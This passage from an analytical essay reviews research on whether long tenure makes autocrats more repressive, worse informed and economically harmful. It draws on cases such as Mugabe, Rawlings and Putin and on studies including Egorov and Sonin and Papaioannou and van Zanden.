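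*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) describes a similar trap with a different cause. In its model, the winner of each struggle for power decides whether to execute the loser, and a ruler who has executed someone keeps a reputation for it until death. Anyone who defeats such a ruler risks being executed if the ruler ever returns to power, and so has a reason to execute the ruler first. The ruler can therefore expect to die on losing power, and has no reputation for mercy left to protect by sparing others. In the model, such a ruler always executes a defeated rival who has never executed anyone.

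Nothing is forgotten in this model, so a ruler who has become harsh cannot return to mildness. Egorov and Sonin also find that a winner who has never executed anyone will execute a defeated ruler with a bad reputation, provided the risk of natural death is small enough. Presumably a rival who may soon die anyway is less of a threat. If rulers and their rivals stopped ageing, this condition would be easier to meet, and losing power could become more dangerous.

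### Mugabe and Rawlings

Mugabe took power in 1980 and called for reconciliation between black and white Zimbabweans. Literacy rose from 45% to 80% during the 1980s, and he made the shortlist for the Nobel Peace Prize. In the same decade, his government killed supporters of his rival Joshua Nkomo in a campaign known as the Gukurahundi. Nobody punished Mugabe for it, and according to one biographer he started to believe he could get away with anything. His government became more repressive again when a new party, the Movement for Democratic Change, began to threaten his hold on power. The opposition politician Roy Bennett thought Mugabe stayed in power mainly because he feared revenge for the Gukurahundi.

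Jerry Rawlings became less repressive over time. After seizing power in Ghana in December 1981, he had opponents arrested, tortured and killed, and he ended the free press. Unrest and foreign pressure quickly followed. By the early 1990s he was a favourite of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and he stepped down after two terms under a new constitution. His main rival won the election of December 2000, which led to Ghana's first peaceful transfer of power since independence in 1957.

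Larcom and colleagues attribute the difference to timing. Rawlings met serious opposition before his stock of wrongdoing had passed the critical level, and Mugabe met it afterwards. But nobody has measured either man's stock or critical level. We infer that Rawlings was below his critical level because he improved, and we would infer the opposite if he had become worse.

The Gukurahundi also fits the model poorly. In the model's basic version, a ruler who takes no pleasure in repression steals but doesn't repress anyone until an opposition forms, whereas Mugabe's government carried out mass killings in its first decade. One could argue from those killings that he was harsh from the start and that the world noticed only later. Mugabe was 56 when he took power and 84 in 2008, so we can't separate the effects of fear, tenure and age in his case.

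Other rulers changed at very different points. Caligula became vicious about two years into his reign, if the Roman sources are fair to him. Bashar al-Assad of Syria released more than 600 political prisoners after taking over in 2000, but by 2005 his government was more repressive than ever. Kenneth Kaunda took power in Zambia in 1964, had made it a one-party state by 1972 and governed under emergency rule from 1976. But he grew milder in the 1980s, legalised opposition parties in 1990, and left office peacefully after losing the 1991 election. If tenure itself made rulers harsher, Kaunda should have been at his harshest in 1990. His case also conflicts with the model, because after so many years of repression he should have been well past the critical level.

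A shortage of money might explain why some rulers became less repressive late in their tenure. A ruler with less to spend can't pay for heavy repression, so the critical level rises and the harsh steady state becomes less harsh. If the ruler has little enough money, that steady state disappears. Aid to Zimbabwe grew from $26 million in 1979 to $849 million in 1984. Aid to Kenya fell from $2 billion in 1989 to $442 million in 1999, and its president, Daniel arap Moi, became less repressive over that decade. But aid to Kenya fell because the Cold War had ended, and Moi also faced an uprising in 1990, so the loss of aid may not have been what changed him.

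A better test of the fear of punishment is what rulers do when offered protection from it. Larcom and colleagues list several repressive rulers who left after being offered asylum or amnesty, including Idi Amin of Uganda, Mengistu Haile Mariam of Ethiopia and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines. All three were already close to losing power, so the offers may have determined only where they went.

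Mugabe was reportedly ready to step down after losing an election in 2008. His generals persuaded him to stay because they feared the International Criminal Court would prosecute them. One of them reportedly said, "The Old Man is staying, because I'm not ending up in The Hague." If that account is right, the government stayed in power partly because of its generals' crimes, and Mugabe's own fear was not the deciding factor.

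### Personal power and strong elites

Generals can push a ruler towards repression, but they can also refuse to carry it out. A ruler who personally controls the security forces doesn't have to worry about such a refusal. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships*, test whether personal power affects repression. They measure how concentrated power is in the ruler's hands, rather than classifying each dictatorship as personalist or not, so they can detect changes within a single regime. They conclude that greater personalism increases repression.

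Joseph Wright, one of the co-authors, measures personalism with a related score that combines eight indicators, listed in *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize*. They include whether the ruler personally controls the security apparatus and appointments to high office, whether he or she has created a paramilitary group, whether appointments depend only on loyalty, and whether the ruler purges the military.

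If personalism, rather than time in office itself, makes rulers more repressive, then time in office matters only so far as rulers use it to gather power. A ruler whom a strong party kept in check for twenty years might not become more repressive, while one who started with no checks could be most repressive in the first year.

This finding calls for caution for two reasons. Military purges often involve jailing or killing officers, so a measure of personalism that counts purges partly overlaps with repression. A threat to the ruler could also cause both personalism and repression. After a failed coup, a ruler may take personal control of the army and arrest civilian opponents in the same month, so both would rise together even if neither caused the other.

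Strong elites, like weak ones, can make the public less safe. *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (Kaire 2026) describes research on dictatorships that opened their economies to trade and private business. About half of them went on to commit more human rights abuses. Kaire argues that party officials and officers see a new business class as a threat to their influence. If these insiders are strong enough to stage a coup, the ruler has to reassure them, and cracking down on outsiders is one way to do so. Where elites are weak, the ruler has no need to do this. Mexico's presidents, for example, began to repress an opposition they had tolerated for years, to make up for reforms the party elite disliked. Kaire also expected liberalising rulers to become especially repressive if they faced international prosecution, because that gives them another reason to do whatever keeps the elite on their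 side.

Frantz and colleagues look at personalism in dictatorships generally, while Kaire looks at what happens when economic reform frightens the elite, so their findings don't directly contradict each other. Together, they mean that concentrating power removes both people who might have refused an order to repress and people whom the ruler might have repressed others to please. Judging by Frantz and colleagues' result, removing the first group usually has the larger effect.

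### Many rulers start harsh

New rulers have their own reasons to repress. Opponents don't yet know how a new ruler will respond to a protest and may be tempted to find out. *Repressing for reputation* (Licht and Allen, 2018) argues that a new ruler can discourage this by being tough early. A ruler who belongs to the old regime can rely on its reputation, but a ruler who has broken with it has to build a new one.

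Licht and Allen tested whether rulers become more repressive over time, using changes in the intensity of repression from 1990 to 2005. When leaders who broke with the previous regime took over, repression rose for a short time. The longer these leaders stayed in power, the less likely they were to change the level of repression. Leaders with close ties to the old administration showed neither pattern.

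A ruler could start out highly repressive and stay that way for thirty years, so a lower chance of change doesn't necessarily mean an improvement. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that rulers generally get harsher over time, since most of the changes come early in their tenure. Research on coups points the same way. In *Repression after Coups*, Aaskoven and Bjørnskov study Latin America and the Caribbean since 1920. They note that coups tend to lead to more repression, and find that the increase is larger when the coup removes a left-wing government. Such governments often have the support of unions or other mass organisations, which could mobilise protests against the new ruler.

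Rawlings fits this pattern well. So does the first half of Mugabe's rule, since he had also replaced an old regime and faced a rival with a large following. But early reputation-building can't explain his later crackdown.

### The ruler's age

*The effects of economic development on democratic institutions and repression* (Kemnitz and Roessler, 2022) mainly studies income and education, but it also gives some evidence on age. Its fullest analysis of repression covers 219 leaders of nondemocratic governments in 85 countries over 29 years. It uses the CIRI index, reversed and rescaled so that 100 is the most repressive score. One step on the original index equals 12.5 points.

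| Difference in the previous year | Associated change in repression (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Civil war | +17.5 |
| Smaller armed conflict inside the country | +11.7 |
| Repression 10 points higher | +3.3 |
| Regime 10 years older | +1.3 |
| Ruler 20 years older | −1.6 (not significant) |

The estimate for age is −0.08 points a year, with a standard error of 0.07. For a ruler who is 20 years older, the plausible range is therefore about 4 points less repression to 1 point more, so any harmful effect of age here must be small.

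However, Kemnitz and Roessler used the ruler's age only as a control variable and did not include tenure. The estimate for age may therefore include some of the effect of tenure, and the two effects could cancel out if old age makes rulers milder but long tenure makes them harsher. The age of the regime has a significant effect, but it is a poor substitute for tenure because a regime can outlast many rulers. The effect is also small, since on these figures a regime would have to last more than a century longer to match the effect of a civil war.

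The third row bears on whether repression leads to more repression. If repression jumped by 30 points in one year, this estimate implies that about 10 of those points would remain the next year and about 3 the year after. This seems to count against the idea that a crackdown traps the ruler into more crackdowns. But the method estimates a single average effect, whereas in Larcom and colleagues' model small crimes fade and only large ones trap the ruler. If a few rulers are trapped and most are not, the average effect could still be this small.

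### Does repression keep rulers in power?

Long-serving rulers might also be more repressive because repression helped them stay in power. Escribà-Folch (2013), in *Repression, political threats, and survival under autocracy*, examined how repression and survival in office affect each other and found that repression does help dictators survive. Political terror, such as torture and killing, lowered only the risk of leaving office peacefully and by regular means. Restrictions on civil liberties lowered both that risk and the risk of violent and irregular removal, probably because people who can't meet or publish find it hard to organise.

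Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, by contrast, found in a 2010 study that physical repression had no significant effect on how long leaders survived. Davenport, RezaeeDaryakenari and Wood (2021), in *Tenure through Tyranny?*, suggest that such averages miss something, because repression can protect a ruler from one group while provoking another. The army wants a ruler who keeps order, and may stage a coup against one who looks weak. Ordinary people may join a revolt if they think the police have gone too far. With repression R measured from 0 to 1, their model gives

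risk of removal = h × (α/R + βR²)

where h is the country's underlying risk, α is how strongly the army wants repression and β is how strongly the public reacts to it. The first term is the risk of a coup and the second is the risk of a revolution. The total risk is lowest when R = (α/2β)^(1/3). If α is 0.25 and β is 1, the safest level of repression is 0.5. If people become used to repression and β falls by half, the safest level rises to 0.63. So a ruler could become harsher over time simply because the public reacts less, with no change in the ruler's fear or character.

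Davenport and colleagues tested the argument on 69 countries in Africa and Latin America from 1990 to 2006, following 246 periods of rule month by month. They predicted the number of acts of repression in each month from recent protests, violence, past repression and conditions in the country. They then measured unexpected repression as the difference between the actual number and the prediction.

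When repression was two standard deviations below the expected level, the estimated risk of losing power to a coup within 40 months was nearly 4%, with almost no risk of revolution. When it was two standard deviations above, the risk of revolution was about 1.5%, with almost no risk of a coup. Both effects are statistically significant. Taken at face value, they mean that too much repression is less dangerous for a ruler than too little. But percentages this small must be based on a handful of actual coups and revolutions, so I would not put much weight on the difference between the two risks.

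The prediction takes past repression into account, so what counts as unexpected depends on what people are used to. A ruler who tightened control a little each year might never go far above the expected level, and could become very repressive without provoking the revolt that a sudden crackdown would have caused.

If repression helps rulers stay in power, survivor bias will make long tenure look more harmful than it is, and the bias could be large. Under the yearly risks of losing power in Larcom and colleagues' worked example, about two thirds of rulers who repress heavily would still be in power after ten years of organised opposition, compared with almost none of those who don't repress heavily.

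### Threats matter more than years in office

Survivor bias can't fully explain the link between tenure and repression, since the small tenure effects that Melnick and colleagues found on freedom of assembly and torture held up with leader fixed effects. But they found no significant effect on the Political Terror Scale. These results are consistent with Licht and Allen's finding that some new rulers soon settle at a level of coercion. The evidence therefore supports a modest rise in some kinds of repression with tenure, but not a general increase in violence.

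Repression seems to depend more on what happens to a ruler than on how long they have ruled. Armed conflict has by far the largest effect in Kemnitz and Roessler's data, new rulers crack down when they expect a challenge, and Mugabe's government did so when it began to lose elections. Rulers also repress more when power is concentrated in their hands, according to the personalism finding. Fear of punishment plausibly explains why some rulers keep repressing after the immediate danger has passed, but the support comes mainly from models and selected cases.

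None of these causes requires a ruler to grow old. An unageing ruler who could still lose power would have the same reasons to repress, and more years in which a serious threat might appear. It is much less clear what would happen if the threat of losing power disappeared. Larcom and colleagues' model implies that repression would stop unless the ruler enjoyed it, but every ruler in the data could still be overthrown. Quiet dictatorships don't settle the question either, because some may have had little to fear and others may have been quiet because people were too frightened to protest. According to *Personalization of power and mass uprisings in dictatorships*, mass uprisings occur in fewer than 4% of the years that countries spend under autocratic rule, and nearly 60% of autocratic regimes have never faced a major nonviolent protest campaign.

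## Why advisers tell long-serving rulers less of the truth

A ruler can't learn much from a lack of protest, because frightened people and contented people both stay quiet. The same problem exists among the ruler's ministers and generals, who depend on the ruler for their jobs and sometimes for their lives.

A ruler can be badly informed because advisers hide what they know, because the ruler chose advisers who know little, or because the ruler ignores good advice. These failures have different causes, and they may not all get worse with time in office.

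### Applause that nobody can trust

Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, gives the example of the Roman emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he did. Greek cities that held musical contests began sending him every prize for the lyre, and dinner guests begged him to sing and then applauded wildly. Nero decided that only the Greeks appreciated music. He could not find out whether he played well, because nobody could safely criticize his playing.

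Wintrobe argues that fear makes people hide their opinions from a ruler. The more the ruler can hurt them, the less truthfully they speak, so the ruler knows less about who is discontented and has more reason to feel insecure. This is known as the dictator's dilemma. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly expressing a view one doesn't hold. Each person weighs the discomfort of lying against the punishment for honesty, so heavier punishments lead more people to lie.

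Nicolae Ceauşescu of Romania is the usual modern example. In 1968, tens of thousands of people cheered him in Bucharest's Palace Square when he denounced the invasion of Czechoslovakia. In late 1989 he spoke there again, to a crowd that party officials had hastily assembled. The crowd jeered, which visibly shocked him, and he and his wife were dead within four days.

Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024) agree in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* that fear hides discontent, but argue that it doesn't always make the ruler less secure. The police who frighten people into silence can also stop a revolt. Fear also keeps the opposition from knowing how many people would join it.

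In their model, the ruler and the opposition first see whether the public cheers. The ruler then decides whether to call out the security forces, which is costly but always prevents a revolt. If the ruler doesn't, the opposition can mount a challenge, which succeeds only if the ruler is in fact unpopular. Suppose that 40% of rulers are popular and that popular rulers always get cheers. Then, for a ruler who hears cheering,

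chance of really being popular = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × chance that an unpopular ruler gets cheers)

In the table, which uses illustrative numbers, the opposition challenges if it puts the chance that the ruler is unpopular above 30%.

| Repression | Chance that an unpopular ruler gets cheers | Chance that a ruler who gets cheers is popular | Cost of calling out the forces (share of what power is worth) | What happens after cheering |
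|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 77% | 85% | Nobody challenges the ruler |
| Moderate | 50% | 57% | 60% | The ruler takes the risk, the opposition challenges, and the ruler falls if unpopular |
| High | 90% | 43% | 10% | The ruler calls out the forces and survives |

Under high repression the ruler knows least but stays in power, because calling out the forces is cheap enough to do every time. Under low repression the cheers are believable, so the ruler faces no dilemma, although an unpopular ruler will usually hear jeers and have to pay heavily for protection. Fear is most dangerous to the ruler under moderate repression, when it makes the cheers unreliable but calling out the forces is still expensive.

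Gehlbach and colleagues compare Ceauşescu to the ruler in the middle row, though few people would call his Romania moderately repressive. The model does not include time in office, so a ruler who was equally feared in year one and year thirty would be equally ignorant in both.

### An adviser paid for agreeing

Advisers may also hide the truth when they have nothing to fear. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) studied firms in which bosses judge workers' performance by personal opinion. The incentives that such a firm uses to make its workers work hard also give them a reason to agree with the boss.

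Suppose a ruler wants to know whether a neighbour's army would collapse if attacked, and both answers are equally likely. The ruler's hunch is right 60% of the time. An adviser who studies the question will be right 80% of the time. The truth won't come out for years, so the ruler pays the adviser a bonus if the report agrees with the hunch.

This bonus works if the adviser doesn't know the ruler's hunch. An honest report agrees with the hunch 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) and a guess agrees 50% of the time, so the adviser earns the bonus more often by doing the work. But an adviser who knows the hunch can earn the bonus every time by repeating it. The ruler then learns nothing, because the report is just the ruler's own hunch, which is right only 60% of the time.

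An adviser with only a vague idea of the ruler's opinion can still gain by echoing it. Suppose the adviser has heard the ruler make a remark at dinner, and such remarks reveal the ruler's hunch correctly three times in four. When the remark disagrees with the adviser's research, an honest report has a 30% chance of earning the bonus and a report that follows the remark has a 70% chance. The honest report has the better chance only if such remarks reveal the hunch correctly less than 56% of the time.

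If the ruler paid a fixed salary instead, the adviser would have no reason to lie, but also no reason to do the research. Prendergast shows that firms may still do best by giving up incentive pay for the sake of honesty, and that the desire to conform is likely to lead to more centralised decision-making.

Time in office could matter in itself here, unlike in the dictator's dilemma. A new ruler's advisers have to guess what the ruler wants to hear, but after twenty years of speeches, promotions and dismissals they know, even if they fear the ruler no more than before. This is an inference from a theory about firms. If it is right, the problem would not depend on the ruler's age, and advisers would only get to know an unageing ruler's opinions better over time.

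### Why rulers hire people who know less

Rulers often prefer more loyal but less able advisers, because capable people are better at noticing when the ruler is weak and at switching sides in time. An economist who helped develop this theory explains this in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013).

Egorov and Sonin build this choice into their model of the invasion of Ukraine. In any year the ruler may be in danger, and will then fall unless they take costly precautions. Only the adviser can investigate. An opponent may secretly offer the adviser a reward that the opponent will pay after taking power. To earn it, an adviser who sees danger has to report that all is well. If the danger was real, the ruler falls and the adviser collects. If it was a false alarm, the ruler survives, discovers the lie and punishes the adviser. An adviser who sees danger will therefore lie only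 if the reward is larger than

w + (w + π) × (1 − q)(1 − θ) / (qθ)

where w is the adviser's pay, π is the punishment, q is the chance that the ruler is in danger and θ is the chance that the adviser's investigation gives the right answer.

The table assumes a 20% chance of danger and a punishment worth four years' pay. Rewards average three years' pay, and small ones are more common than large ones.

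| Adviser is right | Chance that a danger the adviser sees is real | Reward needed for a lie (years' pay) | Ruler's risk of losing power | Chance that the ruler pays for precautions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 14% | 6% |
| 90% | 69% | 3.2 | 8% | 17% |
| 80% | 50% | 6.0 | 6% | 28% |
| 60% | 27% | 14.3 | 8% | 44% |

An adviser who is never wrong can lie about a threat without risk, because the ruler is then certain to fall. One who is right 60% of the time will suspect a false alarm and stay loyal unless the reward for betrayal is enormous. The adviser who is right 80% of the time keeps the ruler safest of the four. Better-informed advisers are more likely to betray the ruler, but they also save the ruler money on unnecessary precautions.

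The best adviser therefore depends on how much the ruler has to lose. With these numbers, a ruler should choose the adviser who is always right if losing power would be less than about twice as bad as taking precautions, and the 90% adviser if it would be two to five times as bad. Above that, the 80% adviser is better. Repression pushes rulers toward less accurate advisers, because rulers who have killed opponents expect to die if they lose power. They then have to rely on the same mediocre advisers for other decisions, including those that give nobody a motive to betray them.

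*The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov 2016) models a subordinate who chooses how loyal to be. More loyalty raises the ruler's chance of survival, but the subordinate also has an ordinary job, such as running economic policy. The "outside options" are the subordinate's prospects without this ruler, so someone whom no other ruler would employ has much more reason to defend the present one.

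Loyalty and competence don't always conflict. Egorov and Sonin mention a model by McMahon and Slantchev in which the ruler appoints the most competent general and keeps the army short of money. They also cite five empirical studies that found a trade-off between loyalty and competence in various settings. These studies are good evidence that the trade-off exists, but not that it gets worse the longer a ruler stays in office.

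In Egorov and Sonin's model, advisers don't have to get worse the longer a ruler stays in power. Where the winners of power struggles spare the losers, rulers have less to fear and can keep able advisers for as long as they rule. An earlier version of the paper cites 19th-century Mexico, where 17 of 54 leaders held the office more than once. Advisers get worse only after someone resorts to repression, which often happens late in a ruler's career but could happen in the first year. Francisco Franco of Spain brought in technocratic reformers in 1957, almost two decades after winning the civil war. His regime had by then become much less repressive, so his case fits an explanation based on repression better than one based on years in power.

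Egorov and Sonin also point to evidence that autocrats pursue worse policies towards the end of their rule. But rulers often fall because their policies have failed, so bad final years don't show that long rule made them govern worse. The Jones and Olken study they cite found that individual autocrats matter a great deal, but not that they do more damage the longer they rule.

### Rulers who stop listening

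Good advice helps only if the ruler uses it. Most people give advice too little weight, and psychologists have tested whether power makes this worse. In a typical experiment, participants estimate a quantity, see an adviser's estimate and give a final answer. Someone who first says 60, sees an estimate of 100 and settles on 70 has moved a quarter of the way toward the adviser's estimate.

Even a competent person can make worse judgments by ignoring advice. Suppose a ruler and an adviser each estimate the size of an enemy army, and each is typically wrong by 10,000 soldiers, with unrelated errors. If the ruler averages the two estimates, the typical error falls to about 7,100, compared with about 8,200 if the ruler gives the adviser's estimate only 20% of the weight.

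*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reports four studies in which people with more power took less advice. In one, a field survey, professionals rated their own power and confidence, and their coworkers rated how much advice they took. Others used advice-taking tasks. See and colleagues found that powerful people took less advice because they were more confident in their own judgment, and that neither mood nor failure to consider other people's points of view explained the effect. According to NYU Stern, the powerful also gave less accurate answers than they would have if they had taken more of the advice. Tost et al. (2012) argue that power can make people discount advice even from experts.

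A president is in a very different position from an office manager or a volunteer in an experiment. Many experiments create a feeling of power by asking people to remember a time when they had control over someone else. They show that this feeling can make people listen less within minutes, but not whether the effect accumulates over decades or fades as people get used to power. If confidence is what makes powerful people listen less, a ruler's record should also matter. Someone who has survived three coups and won two wars against expert advice has more reason to be overconfident than a beginner.

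It's also hard to tell whether a real ruler who ignores advice is overconfident, because ignoring advisers is sensible if they only repeat the ruler's opinions. A ruler who has spent years among flatterers may have learned to discount everyone, including any minister who tells the truth.

### Fear, personal power or years in office?

Researchers can count how often officials praise a ruler in public, though they can't observe enough private meetings to measure how honest advisers are. In *Personalization and Elite Rhetoric*, Baturo and Khokhlov (2025) measured the share of words referring to Vladimir Putin or his office in 1,055 annual addresses by Russian regional governors from 2007 to 2023. They compared each region with itself over time, so regions that habitually fawn, such as Chechnya, don't drive the results.

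Governors mentioned Putin more after arrests of senior officials in their own region. The estimated difference between no arrests and five was about 1.2 standard deviations, though no region had as many as five in a year. Governors also mentioned him more when he was popular. Moving from his lowest approval rating to his highest added about five mentions to a speech, or half a standard deviation. Economic growth and the oil price made no detectable difference.

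Mentions were low from 2008 to 2011, when Putin was prime minister, roughly doubled after he returned to the presidency in 2012, and peaked in 2018. They then fell until 2021, along with arrests and his popularity, and rose again after the invasion of Ukraine. These swings suggest that time in office was not the main cause, since it should have produced a steady rise. Mentions did trend upward over the whole period, loosely following his growing personal power, but Baturo and Khokhlov did not test the effect of his tenure separately.

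Soviet party congresses also show the effect of fear. At the 1927 congress, 187 speakers mentioned Stalin 282 times, and some still felt able to argue with what he had said. After a wave of political arrests in the early 1930s, speakers at the 1934 congress mentioned him at seven times the 1927 rate. By the next congress, in 1939, more than half of the 1934 participants had fallen victim to purges. Speakers there mentioned Stalin 3,134 times, including 117 times in a single speech by Lazar Kaganovich.

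Leonid Brezhnev's case is better support for the view that time in office matters. Speakers at party congresses mentioned him an average of 1.7 times each in 1966, 2.3 times in 1971 and 3.7 times in 1976, without anything like Stalin's terror. But Brezhnev also gained power over his colleagues in those years, and three congresses are too few to separate the effect of that power from the effect of his time in office.

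Public praise is an imperfect measure of private honesty. An official who flatters the ruler on television may be frank in a closed meeting, but may also have learned that frankness is dangerous. Sergei Furgal, the governor of Khabarovsk, had beaten a Kremlin-backed candidate in a landslide, and did not mention Putin by name in his 2020 address. Police arrested him the next day over alleged past crimes. The arrest must have taken longer than a day to prepare, so the speech can't have caused it, but other governors could still conclude that it was risky to leave Putin out.

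On this evidence, fear and personal power matter more than years in office. Long tenure could still have a separate effect by making the ruler's opinions predictable and giving the ruler a long record of past successes. None of this requires the ruler to be old. A ruler who had nothing to fear from advisers could safely hire the best ones, but those advisers could still gain by agreeing with the ruler, who might be even less inclined to listen.

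### Putin and the invasion of Ukraine

Many people regard Putin's decision to invade Ukraine in February 2022 as the clearest recent case of a ruler misled by his own circle. He was 69, had been in power for 22 years and faced few institutional checks. The war became one of the bloodiest between states since the Second World War, and almost a million Russians left the country in the first two years of fighting.

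Egorov and Sonin, drawing on work by journalists, report that he has given as many as seven of his former bodyguards high-level government positions. They also describe his growing reliance on old personal connections rather than professional officials. This fits their model of rulers who choose loyalty over competence, though a former bodyguard isn't necessarily incompetent.

What Putin's advisers told him is much less certain. Citing other researchers, Egorov and Sonin write that he ignored public and private advice from military and foreign policy experts unless it fully supported the war. They also blame such disasters on inner circles that failed to warn the ruler. Both could be true if the experts were outside his inner circle. But if private warnings reached him, the problem was partly that he wouldn't listen, and more honest advisers might have changed nothing.

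*Putin's Outdated Image Lays Bare Russia's Flawed Political Decision-Making Process* (Pertsev, 2025) describes a later public exchange. Moscow's mayor, Sergei Sobyanin, told Putin that the average salary in the city was 160,000 rubles a month. Putin replied that it was more than that, and Sobyanin didn't argue. Pertsev infers that nobody around Putin is willing to point out his mistakes. But Sobyanin had given Putin an unwelcome figure, and Putin rejected it, so the incident is better evidence that Putin doesn't listen than that his officials hide things from him. Officials who see this happen may not bother to give him unwelcome figures next time, though.

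Wintrobe's version of the dictator's dilemma explains little here. Baturo and Khokhlov consider Russian opinion polls largely free of bias during these years, so Putin could get a fair idea of his own popularity. He seems to have misjudged how hard Ukraine would fight, which he could not have learned from polls of Russians.

Even the claim that he was badly informed is inferred from the result, and a well-informed ruler can also take a gamble and lose. Elected leaders make such mistakes too. Egorov and Sonin note that the US government dramatically underestimated the cost of the civil war that followed its 2003 invasion of Iraq, under a president who had been in office for about two years.

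### How rulers try to get honest information

Rulers know that people lie to them, and a common response is to set up rival agencies and compare their reports. In the earlier example, suppose the ruler hires two advisers who are each right 80% of the time and pays a bonus when their reports agree. Two honest reports will agree 68% of the time, compared with 50% if one adviser guesses, so both have a reason to do the research. But if both know the ruler's hunch, they can repeat it and agree every time. Rival agencies therefore help only if the ruler's opinion stays secret, which gets harder the longer the ruler has been in office and voicing opinions.

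Petitions are safer for both the ruler and the people who complain. China, for example, has offices that receive complaints from the public. A farmer who complains about a corrupt local official isn't challenging the ruler, and the ruler learns something the official would never have reported. Petitions work much less well for complaints about the ruler's own policies. The official named in a petition also has a strong reason to stop it from reaching the capital.

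A ruler can also allow some press freedom. Journalists don't depend on the ruler's favour as ministers do, and they may uncover failures that officials at every level of government have agreed to hide. But Egorov and Sonin point out that relying on the press means sharing power with whoever controls or influences it, just as relying on advisers means sharing power with them. Newspapers also inform the ruler's opponents. A ruler who lets them cover only some subjects, such as bad roads but not the war, will learn from them only about those subjects.

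Managed elections serve a somewhat different purpose, which is to deter the opposition from challenging the ruler. In Gehlbach and colleagues' model, the ruler rigs the vote as much as possible while ensuring that a victory still persuades the opposition not to challenge. At the moderate level of repression in the earlier table, the best election for the ruler is one that an unpopular ruler wins 57% of the time. After a win, the opposition puts the chance that the ruler is popular at 70%, just high enough to deter a challenge. The election raises the ruler's overall chance of surviving without calling out the forces from 57% to 82%.

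Managed elections make the ruler safer but not much better informed, because a loss comes too late to be a useful warning. Wojciech Jaruzelski in Poland and Augusto Pinochet in Chile both had to give up power after losing votes they had allowed. The public doesn't necessarily benefit either. The model implies that when building a repressive state is neither very easy nor very hard, a ruler with managed elections will choose more repression than one without them, because the elections remove some of the danger that comes with repression.

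## Whether long rule makes policy rigid and economies weaker

A ruler who hears little criticism may keep a policy long after it has stopped working. Policy rigidity means failing to change course when conditions change. It differs from stability, which is often good for an economy, since a company will build a factory that takes fifteen years to pay for itself only if it expects the rules to last. Suppose a country depends on copper exports and fixes its currency against the dollar. Keeping that rate for ten years while copper sells well is stability. If the price of copper then permanently halves and the ruler spends the country's reserves defending the old rate, that is rigidity, even though the policy hasn't changed.

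Few studies measure rigidity in rulers directly. Most measure economic growth instead, but theft, war and bad luck can slow growth just as rigid policy can. Average income in Zaire fell by more than half under Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled from 1965 to 1997. *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?* (Rizio and Skali, 2020) describes how he built a fortune of about $5 billion, largely from government funds, export earnings and foreign aid. Theft like this can ruin an economy even when the ruler adapts quickly to new circumstances.

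### The "dictator effect"

*The Dictator Effect* (Papaioannou and van Zanden, 2012) is the most direct attempt to link economic growth to years in office. It uses yearly data from 1960 to 2009 for 58 countries in Africa and the Near East, where 40 rulers lasted more than twenty years and 12 of those more than thirty. Its model includes country and year effects and controls for investment, trade, schooling and population growth.

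Each extra year in office was associated with 0.13 percentage points less growth in income per person. If that relationship is linear, growth would be 2.6 points a year lower after two decades, which is more than these countries' average growth of 1.6% a year. The estimate fell to about 0.09 with Latin America included, and stayed between roughly 0.09 and 0.10 with five-year averages or with the years before and after 1992 analyzed separately.

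Inflation also rose with tenure, and five more years in office raised it by about as much as a government crisis did. Institutions got worse. Papaioannou and van Zanden measured them with a democracy score from −10 to +10 and put the loss at about one point after 20 to 25 years. But in their model 83% of each year's score carries over into the next, so the yearly losses add up to nearly four points after 20 years.

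The straight line gives a poor idea of when growth suffers. Papaioannou and van Zanden also sorted years in office into bands, and the table compares growth in each band with growth in years 9 to 14.

| Years in office | Estimated difference in growth (points a year) | Difference a straight line would give |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | +2.7 | +1.2 |
| 5–8 | +1.6 | +0.7 |
| 9–14 | 0 | 0 |
| 15–21 | −0.1 (not significant) | −0.9 |
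| 22–46 | −0.4 (not significant) | about −2 |

Nearly all of the decline comes in about the first ten years. Few rulers last beyond twenty years, so the final estimate is imprecise, with plausible values from 2.4 points lower to 1.6 points higher. If the decline does level off, a ruler in year 200 would do no more harm each year than one in year 12, but the harm would continue for much longer.

The effect also varied between countries. In young states, mostly those independent since the 1960s, each year in office lowered growth by 0.22 points. In older states such as Egypt and Ethiopia there was no such effect, perhaps because their institutions constrain rulers more. In oil-producing countries tenure had no clear effect on growth, although it still weakened institutions. Papaioannou and van Zanden had expected the largest effects in military regimes and monarchies, where power is more personal,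 but found the largest effect on growth in single-party states. Military rulers lasted only 3.6 years on average, which may be too short for a decline to appear.

### Why growth might fall with tenure

The 2012 paper offers two explanations. The first is a shrinking time horizon. A ruler who expects to stay in power for decades has a reason to tax moderately, because a richer country will pay more tax later, but one who expects to be gone soon has little reason not to take everything now. The second is bad information, caused by the dictator's dilemma. The journal version, *The dictator effect* (Papaioannou and van Zanden, 2014), emphasizes bad information and changes in the ruler's personality.

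All three causes predict slower growth, higher inflation and weaker institutions as the years pass, so we can't tell them apart using the main regressions. The difference matters a lot for an unageing ruler, whose time horizon need not shrink but whose officials could still lie. The timing in the table is a hint about which cause matters most. If approaching death were the main cause, growth should drop mostly after year 20, because someone who takes power at 45 usually still has decades to live after ten years in office, and the risk of a coup tends to fall over that time.

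Causation could also run from growth to tenure. Burke (2011), in *Economic growth and political survival*, used changes in commodity prices, rainfall, temperature and trading partners' incomes to isolate growth that leaders had not caused. Across 160 countries, faster growth made leaders more likely to keep their jobs, in autocracies as well as democracies. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, found that one percentage point less growth goes with a 0.5-percentage-point higher chance that the leader changes that year. Papaioannou and van Zanden's model doesn't account for this effect, which should make long-serving rulers look better than they are and so can't easily explain why they look worse.

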